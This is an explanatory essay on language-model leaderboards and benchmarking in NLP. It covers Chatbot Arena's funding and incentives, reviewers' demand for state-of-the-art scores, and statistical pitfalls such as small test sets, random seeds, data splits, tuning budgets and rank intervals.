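Developers now normally announce a new language model with a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of its rivals. They usually pick the tests and often run them themselves, which makes an outside ranking more valuable as publicity. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on Chatbot Arena on the 14th, a version of ChatGPT replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues doubt that Google could have regained first place in a day without testing several versions at once.

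Independent testing is expensive, particularly for models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports the bills of Artificial Analysis, which sells access to its data, and notes that the expense makes such testing difficult for startups and university laboratories.

Chatbot Arena began as an academic project and became a company, which raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. These companies pay for private evaluations of their models, a service that began in September 2025. Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round* reports that revenue was running at $30 million a year by December. Asplund's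 *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that it had reached $100 million a year by June 2026. The site's roughly five million monthly users vote without pay, in return for free access to the models.

In DARPA's contests, the agency paid and a government institute usually did the scoring. TREC still forbids entrants to advertise their results. Arena earns its money from companies whose models it ranks and who want good rankings to show their customers. That doesn't mean these companies can buy a better score, and the ranking would soon lose most of its value if people believed it was for sale. But according to the investment research firm Sacra, they pay by the number of votes and requests they use, so Arena earns more when they test more versions of their models. This gives Arena a financial reason to refuse the limit that Singh and colleagues proposed.

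## What pushes researchers to chase the top score?

A company that sells a language model wants a high ranking to show its customers, but a university researcher mostly needs accepted papers. Hiring and grant committees often can't judge NLP work themselves, so they go by where it was published and give more weight to conferences that reject most submissions. In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) say they know of no serious proposal to change this. They think any experiment would need very brave students who were willing to graduate without a single "respectable" publication.

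### How reviewers come to rely on the top score

The number of people publishing at ACL's conferences and journals rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, according to *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023). More papers need more reviewers, who work for free and have a few hours for each paper, which isn't long enough to rerun an experiment.

Conferences ask these reviewers to help find roughly the best quarter of the submissions. Rogers and Augenstein consider this impossible. If a few papers are excellent and most of the rest are about equally good, the worst accepted paper is hardly better than the best rejected one. Reviewers also have to compare different kinds of faults, such as an incomplete evaluation in one paper and a very narrow application in another. In 2006 SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, assigned up to nine extra reviewers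 to its difficult cases, and the people who had to discuss those papers were reportedly "nearly driven insane".

NIPS, a leading machine learning conference (now NeurIPS), had two committees judge the same tenth of its submissions in 2014. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 57 percent. If both had picked a quarter of the papers at random, the figure would have been about 75 percent. (Rogers and Augenstein write that the committees disagreed on 57 percent of all the papers, but two committees that each accept about a quarter can't disagree on more than half.)

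Reviewers in this position tend to replace the hard question with an easier one. Even someone who knows little about the topic can see from the results table whether a system beats the state of the art. The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?* also points out that a reviewer who has found one reason for a low score can move on to the next job on a long list. Rogers began a blog post on the subject with a researcher's complaint about a three-line review for the EMNLP conference in 2019, which mainly objected that "the results do not beat the state of the art models".

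Authors adapt to such reviews. An author with an interesting finding about pronouns, for example, has good reason to add a model that beats the record by 0.3 points and mention it in the abstract. The next author then has a higher score to beat. Rogers and Augenstein add that because reviewers expect a comparison with the latest system, authors' experiments can be out of date by the time they submit them.

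Rogers and Augenstein list other shortcuts reviewers take, namely prejudice against imperfect English, languages other than English, unfashionable topics, simple methods and papers that contribute a dataset instead of a model. Completely new ideas also suffer, because reviewers have no earlier results to compare them with. Most of these habits favour small improvements on familiar tests, but a high score doesn't guarantee acceptance. The paper introducing ELMo, an influential language model, reported record scores on several benchmarks, yet it got low marks from reviewers at one conference before winning an award at another.

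Rogers and Augenstein draw on experience, conversations with colleagues and studies of other fields, and don't count how often reviewers reject papers for lacking a record score. They found only four conference papers about peer review in the ACL Anthology, none of which tested one reviewing policy against another. The organisers of EMNLP 2020, who were in a better position to know, offer some confirmation. They say in *Advice on Reviewing for EMNLP* (2020) that some reviewers at earlier ACL conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art.

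### SOTA-chasing and its costs

Kenneth Church and Valia Kordoni criticized *SOTA-chasing* in a 2022 paper. They use the term for papers that report a new best score but contribute little of lasting value. They don't object to evaluation itself, and Church, who had already written several histories of evaluation in the field, gives DARPA's tests much of the credit for reviving the field's funding. SOTA-chasing is hard to measure under this definition because lasting value only becomes clear years later. Church and Kordoni don't try to count such papers, even among older work.

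Church and Kordoni blame SOTA-chasing for a loss of cooperation. They think leaderboards turn research into a playground argument about whose number is bigger, and they prefer TREC's coopetition. One of their examples is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM had started in 2006 with a system designed for TREC's question-answering contest, found it too weak, and worked on it for five years. Church and Kordoni complain that everyone remembers the victory but hardly anyone remembers how IBM achieved it. However, IBM did publish its methods, so the example mostly shows what people choose to remember.

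They also think that SOTA-chasing has driven away researchers from linguistics, lexicography, psychology and philosophy. Some reviewers now say that BERT works so well that hand-built resources such as FrameNet, a database of the situations that words evoke, are unnecessary. For its 2021 conference, ACL organised reviewing by areas that resembled the chapters of a computational linguistics textbook. But the search page for the programme suggested datasets and models, such as SQuAD and BERT, as topics.

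Church and Kordoni first noticed linguists' estrangement from ACL in 2014, at a workshop in memory of Charles Fillmore, the linguist behind FrameNet. Participants worried that ACL no longer had any use for their work. This was four years before GLUE and BERT, and statistical papers had already taken over ACL's conferences by about 2000. Leaderboards may have made linguists feel less welcome, but many had probably left before leaderboards existed.

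Their last concern is inflated expectations. The public remembers reports that computers read or translate better than people but soon forgets the caveats, and disappointment could lead to another collapse in funding. Church saw the limits of machine translation himself when he worked for a Chinese company without speaking Chinese. He found the translation of its meetings amazingly good, but he took a more active part, and was much less tired, when he had a human interpreter. Funding has not collapsed so far. Investment grew enormously after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the systems improved a great deal.

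### Weak leadership and poor reviewing

Church and Kordoni name a lack of leadership as one of two causes of SOTA-chasing. A few influential people, such as Charles Wayne at DARPA and Fred Jelinek, who managed much of IBM's work on speech and translation, used to set long-term goals. By 2022, Church and Kordoni thought, the goals depended instead on clicks and downloads on sites such as Papers with Code and Hugging Face. A student who needs an acceptance at the next conference can pick a leaderboard from a list where progress seems likely. Established researchers can think further ahead, but students greatly outnumber them.

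The other cause is poor reviewing, which Church and Kordoni attribute mainly to sending papers to the wrong people. ACL had recently introduced ACL Rolling Review, which relied heavily on software to assign papers and no longer sorted them by area. All authors, including students, had to review. In one case the system gave a paper to two reviewers who worked closely together. Authors who can't count on expert reviewers need an argument that any reviewer will accept, and a record score is the simplest one.

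Church and Kordoni want people who know the area to assign the papers, and they want reviewers chosen from researchers whose work the papers cite. In 1999 Church spent two minutes per paper sending EMNLP's submissions to subcommittees. At that speed, ten people working ten hours each could assign to subcommittees the roughly 3,000 papers that ACL received in November 2021, though the subcommittees would still have to find the reviewers.

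Most of the evidence for both causes is anecdotal, though some of the anecdotes are first-hand. EMNLP's reviewers were already demanding record scores in 2019, before Rolling Review existed, so Rolling Review can at most have made the habit worse.

### Interviews with 26 researchers

Gururaja and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. They selected people from different career stages and research areas, and asked them to recommend others. About 18 worked at universities and eight in industry. The interviews lasted an hour on average, and each began with a comparison between the field when the person entered it and the field now. The team then labelled interview passages by theme, revising the labels as new themes came up.

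Senior researchers remembered a small community, centred on a few American institutions, where everyone knew each other. DARPA provided "patient money" and asked for few results in return. People judged a system by watching a demonstration and were impressed if no machine had done such a thing before. Interviewees disagreed about whether the change to benchmarks was an improvement. Some missed the willingness to take risks, and pointed out that neural networks had gone without funding for years because they did not immediately score well. Others said that comparing results had brought people together and got rid of elegant methods that didn't work.

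One interviewee blamed DARPA's leadership for the pressure to produce numbers. Anthony Tether, who became the agency's director in 2001, reportedly replaced grants for wild ideas with metrics that contractors had to meet every year. This makes Church and Kordoni's first cause less convincing, since a strong leader can also demand short-term improvements in a score.

Many interviewees still considered benchmarks necessary, but nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. Gururaja and colleagues conclude that a higher score is the only kind of result that authors don't have to justify to reviewers. One senior researcher said the immediate goal of a typical paper is to "get another 2%" and have its score printed in bold in the table. Researchers in industry complained that most academic benchmarks did not represent real tasks. Others said NLP researchers knew remarkably little about people,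 given the field's subject.

The interviews also suggest reasons that have little to do with reviewers. After each major new method, researchers rush to apply it to every existing task. Interviewees had a low opinion of this work, but it is quick, it usually succeeds, and other researchers cite it. One interviewee joked that you could find such papers in their own publication list by sorting it by number of citations. A mid-career researcher was happy to leave "pushing numbers" to graduate students. Some people had done this kind of work early on in case a riskier project failed.

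Shared software has also made it easier to chase the top score. Interviewees described new students getting started in a few weeks instead of six months, and reaching state-of-the-art results within an hour of taking up a problem. In 2021, 46.7 percent of the papers in the ACL Anthology cited BERT. A researcher who tries something the standard tools don't support has to build much more from scratch and will probably score worse at first.

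Everyone interviewed had published at least three papers in the field, and nearly all worked at Western institutions, mostly in North America. People who had left NLP, perhaps because of these pressures, were not interviewed. The paper usually reports that "many" or "some" participants held a view, without giving numbers. It is therefore good evidence of how established researchers understand the incentive, but not of how many papers the incentive has changed.

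### What a leaderboard leaves out

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) treats a leaderboard as if it were a customer for language systems, alongside the people who use them. Economists call the benefit a customer gets from a product *utility*. A user's utility depends on accuracy, but also on speed, size, energy use, and whether the system works equally well for different groups of people. The leaderboard's utility depends only on rank, and a system's rank changes only when it overtakes another.

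Here is an invented example. A shop wants to sort a million customer messages a month, and each correctly sorted message saves it two cents. The record on the relevant benchmark is 92.0 percent. Two new systems appear, and they happen to be as accurate on the shop's messages as on the benchmark:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 91.5% |
| Cost per message | 1 cent | 0.1 cent |
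| Place on the leaderboard | first | third |
| Monthly savings | $18,460 | $18,300 |
| Monthly cost | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Net benefit to the shop | $8,460 | $17,300 |

System B is worth twice as much to the shop, but System A sets the record and probably leads to a paper. Suppose System B's developers raise its accuracy to 91.9 percent. The shop saves another $80 a month, but the ranking stays the same. A further 0.2 points would save the shop only another $40 a month but take System B past the old record and into second place.

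Other users may choose differently from the shop. System A sorts 8,000 more messages correctly each month and costs $9,000 more, so it is the better choice for anyone who would pay more than about $1.13 for each additional correct answer, as a hospital might well do. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore want users to produce their own rankings, instead of proposing a better formula for everyone. They want leaderboards to require figures for size, speed, energy use and training time, so that users can set their own weights. They would also like leaderboards to show the score for the group of people a system serves worst, because a good average can conceal poor results for a minority.

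In an example with realistic scores, a simple word-counting model gets 78 percent on a task, an older neural network 81, and a large model based on BERT 92. Many users would be happy with a small, fast model that got 85, but few people have a reason to build one because it would not come near first place. Most entries on the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, were large models that scored above 85. That leaderboard already listed each model's size but did not use it in the ranking.

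Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that people build efficient models anyway. DistilBERT, for instance, is 40 percent smaller than BERT and 60 percent faster, and keeps 97 percent of its performance. Its makers measured that performance on GLUE, so a benchmark that didn't measure size or speed was still useful to people who cared about them. The economic argument also leaves out that leaderboards influence researchers through reviewers, employers and customers, who could look at other figures if they wanted to. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky respond that leaderboards should require those figures, since developers have little reason to volunteer them.

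### Bigger models and more data

Rogers had made a related complaint in June 2019, in a blog post called *How the Transformers Broke NLP Leaderboards*. (Transformers are the type of neural network behind BERT and nearly all later language models.) She argued that a record achieved just by using more data and computing power is not research news. Suppose a new model has a different design from the old one, has also learned from ten times as much text, and scores three points higher. It takes first place on the leaderboard, but nobody can tell whether the design contributed anything, because the old model might have scored just as well with the same text.

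Money also matters, because a university group with a good idea may be unable to train a model large enough to show it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if leaderboards reported costs, such groups could compete on efficiency. They mention GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and set records on several tasks in 2020. Other researchers could not rebuild it, and its owner allowed only some of them to use it.

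Many experts agreed with Rogers, according to TOPBOTS, a website that summarises AI research. It also reports that Sebastian Ruder, then a research scientist at DeepMind, was more favourable and thought very large models helped reveal the fundamental limits of the current approach. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees were still divided three years later. Some saw making models bigger as an obvious and fairly easy recipe. A minority said that large models had developed abilities nobody expected, and that people underestimated the engineering involved.

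Rogers's objection is strongest when applied to a single comparison. It is weaker as a general rule, because the discovery that language models keep improving with size is among the most important in the field. But a leaderboard is a poor way to show the effect of size, because it lists only each laboratory's best entry. Researchers have to train the same design at several sizes and keep everything else equal.

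### A few datasets from a few institutions

If reviewers reward record scores on well-known tests, researchers are likely to crowd onto those tests. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, looked for signs of this across machine learning. They downloaded data from Papers with Code in June 2021 and examined which datasets researchers had used for 133 tasks, from recognising faces to translating text. This part of the study covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets.

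They measured concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for inequality of income. If researchers working on a task use $n$ datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times they use dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average, then

$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The first fraction corrects for small numbers of datasets. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, papers might use a task's four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The differences between all pairs, counted in both directions, then add up to 360, and $2n^2\bar{x}$ is 800. Dividing 360 by 800 gives 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60.

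The median for a task in 2020 was also 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after allowing for each task's size and age. In the four-dataset example, a rise of that size would increase the leading dataset's share of uses from about 62 to 70 percent.

Datasets from just twelve institutions also accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. Eight were universities or research institutes, including Stanford, Princeton and the Max Planck Society, and the others were Microsoft, Google, AT&T and Facebook. Koch and colleagues suspect that famous datasets attract more use because researchers gain credibility by competing on them, even where a less famous one would suit their problem better, and that the institutions that made them gain influence over what others study.

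NLP was an exception. Its concentration increased significantly more slowly than elsewhere, and in some versions of the analysis it didn't increase at all. NLP researchers also borrowed fewer datasets from other tasks and made more of their own:

| Median across tasks | All fields | Computer vision | NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using a dataset borrowed from another task | 57.8% | 71.9% | 27.4% |
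| Datasets made for the task itself | 62.5% | 53.3% | 76.0% |

Koch and colleagues could not explain the difference. They suggest that NLP's larger research communities may find it easier to produce their own data, but the correlations they report with community size are weak and could easily be due to chance. Language data may also be cheaper to collect and label. Shared tasks could be another reason, since the organizers of a series like SemEval create new datasets every year and prefer new problems to old ones.

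Church and Kordoni cite these results as a sign of where computational linguistics is heading, although the exception for NLP suggests the opposite. Their better observation is that the list of twelve institutions omits the Linguistic Data Consortium and the US National Library of Medicine, which have both supplied data to language researchers for decades. Papers with Code covered machine learning more thoroughly than speech, medicine or search, so a complete record of NLP might have given a different list.

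Concentration isn't necessarily a bad sign. Researchers need to test systems on the same data to compare them, which was the original purpose of common tests. Some data, such as medical records, is available to only a few institutions. Koch and colleagues acknowledge both points and avoid calling the trend harmful in itself, though Koch and David Peterson later argued that benchmarking had led AI into an intellectual monoculture. The study supports the view that machine learning researchers crowd onto famous tests, but it doesn't show how many of the resulting papers were valuable.

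### Advice to reviewers

The organisers of EMNLP 2020 told reviewers not to accept or reject a paper just because of whether its results beat the state of the art. They suggested asking "state of which art?", since a paper might advance efficiency, for example, or make a model easier to understand. They also listed a simple method, a narrow topic and a language other than English as bad reasons for rejection, according to a summary in Ruder's newsletter, *Reviewing, Taking stock, Theme papers, Poisoning and stealing models, Multimodal generation*. Ruder welcomed the advice but did not expect a blog post to change reviewing dramatically.

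Rogers and Augenstein also doubted that it would be enough, because reviewers use shortcuts when they don't know how to decide, and a warning about shortcuts doesn't help them decide. There was already some evidence for this from 2013, when the AI conference AAAI wanted to accept more exciting but imperfect papers and told reviewers how to turn their separate ratings into an overall score. Reviewers often ignored the instructions.

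EMNLP 2020 created a second publication, *Findings*, for solid work that reviewers did not expect to have much impact. It accepted 15.5 percent of submissions, in addition to the 22.4 percent accepted to the main conference. Rogers and Augenstein published their own paper in *Findings*, but they feared that reviewers would mark down unfashionable work to send it there, and that employers would treat *Findings* papers as second-class. EMNLP itself began as a venue for papers that conservative ACL reviewers rejected. Rogers and Augenstein think EMNLP would probably not exist if ACL had offered those authors a *Findings* in 1996.

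They would rather reduce the number of impossible comparisons. Surveys, datasets and new systems could each have their own acceptance quota and review form, as COLING tried in 2018. Reviewers would rate originality and soundness separately, without an overall score, and organisers would announce beforehand which they valued more.

Nobody knows how well any of these measures works. New organisers take over each conference every year, often change several rules at once, and don't compare the results. More than two years after EMNLP's advice, researchers still told Gururaja and colleagues in interviews that reviewers wanted higher scores.

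### What the checklists cover

Conferences now also ask authors to fill in a checklist about their methods when they submit a paper. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared two of these checklists with criticisms from 257 papers about evaluation published between 1981 and 2024. They sorted the criticisms into 22 recurring concerns about data, metrics, hypotheses and reporting. They used language models for much of the labelling and checked every paper's labels by hand.

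ACL's Responsible NLP Research Checklist covers eight of the 22 concerns, and the NeurIPS checklist covers six of those eight. Both cover the split between training and test data, statistical uncertainty, the treatment of human evaluators, the limits of a paper's claims, and the details others need to understand and repeat the work. ACL's checklist also covers contamination and how authors computed their metrics.

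Even eight may be too high, because Dhar and colleagues counted a concern as covered if a checklist addressed any part of it. For example, they counted contamination as covered by ACL's checklist because it discourages tuning a system on held-out data. That rule is sensible but does little about test questions that were already in a language model's training text.

Neither checklist has an item on leaderboard practices, construct validity (the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure), or whether a better score makes a system more useful. These omissions are understandable, since authors can easily state how many times they ran an experiment, but few would admit that their paper offers only a higher score. The checklists also apply to authors, while much of the pressure to report a record comes from reviewers.

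Some of the neglected concerns have also become rarer in research. Seven of the 22, including annotation artifacts (accidental patterns in a dataset that give away the answers), did not appear in any of the 80 papers from 2022 to 2024. Reproducibility became more common, appearing in 1.7 percent of the papers published up to 2021 and 15 percent of those from 2022 to 2024. With only 80 papers, chance in which papers were selected could explain a few of these gaps.

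Dhar and colleagues offer a supplementary checklist for concerns that the official checklists miss, intended as an aid to reflection, not a requirement. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's objection to voluntary cost reports also applies to this checklist, because authors have little incentive to answer extra questions about their work if no conference asks for the answers.

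## Is the winner really better than the runner-up?

A new system's lead over the old one is often too small to show that it is better, although reviewers who reward a record score assume that it is. The lead is uncertain because a test set is a sample. If the organisers of a sentiment contest had collected a different thousand tweets, the same system would have scored a little higher or lower.

The *standard error* estimates how much a score typically varies between such samples. If a system gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, and the items are an independent random sample, then

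$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A system that scores 90 percent on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Its true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of the score, so it could easily be anywhere from 88 to 92 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

F1 has no formula as simple as this one, so researchers often use the *bootstrap*. A program draws items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It recomputes the score on that set and repeats the process thousands of times to measure how much the score varies.

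### Comparing two systems on the same items

Separate standard errors for the two scores overstate the uncertainty about which system is better, because both systems were tested on the same items, and an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. Items that both systems got right, or both got wrong, don't favour either one, so a *paired* test uses only the items where one system was right and the other wrong.

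Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, system A alone is right on 60 and system B alone on 45. A leads by 1.5 points. If the systems were equally good, each of the 105 disagreements would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60 - 45)^2}{60 + 45} = \frac{225}{105} \approx 2.1$$

Equally good systems would produce a gap at least this large about 14 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.14). By convention, researchers call a difference *statistically significant* if p is below 0.05, so A's lead doesn't qualify. A split of 63 to 42 would have been enough.

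The same lead would be more convincing if the systems disagreed less often. If A alone were right on 25 items and B alone on 10, the statistic would be 225/35, or about 6.4, and p would be about 0.01. Readers therefore can't run the test from the two totals alone. They need each system's answer to each item, which papers rarely publish.

### Tests that are too small

A lead that isn't significant may still be real. *Power* is the probability that a statistical test will detect a difference that exists. If A really were 1.5 points better than B, and they disagreed about as often as in the example, a test set of 1,000 items would give a significant result only about three times in ten. Reaching the usual target of 80 percent power would take roughly 3,700 items.

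Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 105 disagreements, only a lead of 2.1 points or more is significant, so any significant result in A's favour would overstate the true lead of 1.5 points.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) applied this reasoning to the GLUE benchmark. It estimated the smallest gain over the best system of May 2020 that each test could detect with 80 percent power, and compared that gain with the average gain in papers that claimed an improvement.

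| GLUE task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tests, the typical gain was much smaller than the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues suggested enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them. They estimated that only 46 percent of the improvements they collected from earlier papers had adequate power, and that about half would have been significant. These figures are rough, because most of the papers reported no significance test and the team had to predict how much the systems' answers overlapped. The figures also concern single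 tasks, since Card and colleagues left the power of comparisons between average GLUE scores for later work.

### Why winning scores are too high

SemEval's 2026 contest on polarization had 67 teams in its final results. Suppose that 67 systems are equally good, that each score has a standard error of 0.95 points, and that the errors are independent. Every difference in their ranking would then be due to chance. The highest of 67 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would be expected to score about 2.2 points above its true level. On average, it would beat the runner-up by about a third of a point.

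The inflation is usually smaller than this because systems share many of their errors. A sarcastic tweet may fool nearly all of them, and a test set with too many sarcastic tweets lowers all the scores together without changing their order. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The 2.2 points become about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.7 at a correlation of 0.9. (It also shrinks if one system is much better than the rest, since that system doesn't need luck to win.)

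A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score benefits in the same way. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, used the 27 versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 as a reference point. Under their assumptions, 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related versions are. Outsiders can't know how similar they are because they never see the lower-scoring versions.

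It is also easy to measure the wrong correlation. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked downloadable models by a plain average over six benchmarks, so a small benchmark counted as much as a large one and contributed more noise. Yang and Chen trained variants of a small Qwen model and scored them on two of the six. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, supplied 9 percent of the questions but 91 percent of the variance in the average. The correlation was 0.90 across individual questions but only 0.46 between the averaged scores. (It rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, so even this depends on what one regards as the sample.)

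Yang and Chen also tested each leaderboard model's lead over the one directly below it. Even with more than 28,000 questions, and before any allowance for unpublished versions, 391 of the 394 leads were not significant. Neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to be close, but the ranking is still informative because a model 100 places higher is probably better. The first-place model's lead was one of the three that were significant, though it might not remain so if its makers had picked the model from many dissimilar versions.

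### Random seeds

Training adds another source of chance. A neural network starts from random numbers and usually reads its training examples in random order. A number called the *seed* determines both, and researchers can choose any seed.

In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran two 2016 systems that find names in text, changing only the random seed between runs. Both systems had been published with scores on the CoNLL 2003 data, and Ma and Hovy had concluded that their system was significantly better than the one by Lample and colleagues.

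| System | Published F1 | Reruns | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The median scores reverse the published order, and none of the 86 reruns of Ma and Hovy's system reached its published score. The systems differed mainly in how they represented the spelling of words. When Reimers and Gurevych kept everything else the same, the two ways of representing spelling did about equally well.

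Picking the seed that does best on the development data did not help much. For the system by Lample and colleagues, the run with the highest development score got 90.31 on the test set, while the run with the second highest got 91.00.

Reimers and Gurevych then trained 1,830 network configurations twice each, with different seeds, on five tasks. The median difference between the two runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.72 points, depending on the task. In the most extreme case, one seed gave an F1 of 82.5 and the other 74.3.

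Some researchers have recommended comparing whole distributions of scores instead of single ones. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), an opinion piece, calls it risky to base such distributions on the seed alone and says researchers should tune the seed like any other setting. Which advice is better depends on the reader's purpose. Someone choosing a finished model can ignore the runs its makers discarded, but someone choosing a method to train on new data will want to know how a typical run turns out.

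### Standard and random splits

Researchers who test part-of-speech taggers (programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on) have long divided the Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text the same way, with sections 0 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for development and 22 to 24 for testing. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) checked whether the ranking of taggers depended on this division. They chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018 that had each claimed the state of the art, and got six to run.

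On the standard split, they reproduced the published order, and every difference was significant. They then divided the sentences at random 20 times, and retrained and retested all six taggers each time. In four of the five pairs of taggers ranked next to each other, the higher-ranked tagger scored significantly higher in at least 19 of the 20 splits. The exception was the Stanford tagger, which had beaten a tagger called LAPOS by 0.13 points on the standard split but beat it significantly in only one random split. On OntoNotes, a re-annotated version of much of the same text, the Stanford tagger never beat LAPOS significantly and scored lower in 14 splits.

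The Penn Treebank result is less damning than "one in 20" sounds, because Gorman and Bedrick used a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests, and the Stanford tagger scored lower than LAPOS in only two of the 20 splits. Its advantage there may have been real but tiny. The OntoNotes result is harder to dismiss. Gorman and Bedrick suspected that years of work on one split had produced systems fitted to its quirks, and they recommended random splits for anyone who wants to establish a new state of the art.

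Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits overstate systems' performance too. Such splits put sentences from the same article in both the training and test data. Gorman and Bedrick had noticed this themselves. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article but only once in the test set, and assigning sentences at random would make such an imbalance much less likely.

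Søgaard and colleagues tested systems on seven tasks, using both random splits and new text of the same general kind, such as headlines from a later year. Random splits made the systems look better on all seven. In one task, BERT had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. Its error rate was 81 percent lower than random guessing's under random splits, but only 45 percent lower on new text.

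They reported one change in ranking, where adding a final layer to a tagger improved its results on random splits but made them slightly worse on new text. They conceded that differences between annotators could explain the tagging results, so this is weak evidence that rankings change, though the evidence that scores are inflated is much stronger. They preferred to address the problem with several independent test sets.

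Random splits show whether a lead depends on a particular division of one collection, and new test sets show whether it carries over to other text. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) attributes the continuing disagreement largely to experiments with too few languages, datasets and splits.

### Tuning budgets

Researchers choose many settings before training a model, such as the number of layers in the network or how strongly each example changes it. They usually try many combinations and report the best result. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) showed that which model wins can depend on how many combinations researchers try.

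"Show Your Work: Improved Reporting of Experimental Results" (Dodge et al., 2019) compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a neural network at sorting film reviews into five grades. It scored 50 random combinations of settings for each on development data. If $F(v)$ is the share of combinations that score $v$ or less, the probability that $n$ random tries all score $v$ or less is $F(v)^n$, from which the paper calculates the expected best score after $n$ tries. Logistic regression was ahead up to about ten tries, and the network after that. A team with time for five tries and a team with time for 50 could therefore each make an honest comparison and announce different winners.

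Researchers seldom reported how much tuning went into a score. Dodge and colleagues needed 55 tries, or about 18 days on one graphics processor, before they could expect to match the published result of BiDAF, a well-known system for the SQuAD reading test. BiDAF's developers may have needed fewer because they knew which settings to try, but they hadn't reported how they searched.

Dodge and colleagues conclude from this that a win stands if the winning system had a smaller tuning budget than its rival, because a larger budget would only have helped it. When the winner had the larger budget, nobody can tell whether the method or the extra tuning made the difference.

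### How often researchers report uncertainty

In a random sample of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, Dodge and colleagues found that 74 percent reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10 percent reported how scores varied and 10 percent reported the number of combinations of settings tried.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This doesn't show an improvement since 2018, because the two studies counted different things in different kinds of paper. The exact figure is uncertain because most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed. Even with a sizeable error, most of the papers would have used neither method to compare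 results.

Now that many teams prompt an existing model instead of training their own, some of the older sources of chance matter less and the choice of prompts matters more. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, audited a ranking from the same study, which compared how consistently eight open models inferred the structure of a prompt. Sarkar used the bootstrap to test how the ranking varied across samples of prompts. The two worst models kept their places in 99 and 86 percent of the samples, the top two in 68 percent each, and the middle four in only 27 to 48 percent. The ranking was reliable enough to rule out the worst model but not to name the best. Switching between two equally reasonable ways of merging repeated runs also changed the results for four of the eight models.

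### Error bars and tied ranks

The simplest fix is to print an error bar beside each score, but readers still have to work out what the bars mean for the ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, instead give each model a range of ranks. They compare it with every other model using paired tests, correct for the number of tests, and count the significant wins and losses. For example, if a model on a leaderboard of ten is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than four, it ranks somewhere from third to sixth.

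Chatbot Arena and WMT's translation contests have both let systems share a rank when human judgments don't clearly separate them. Ties can be awkward, however, because system A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, although A is clearly better than C. Unlike shared ranks, a range of ranks for each system can express this.

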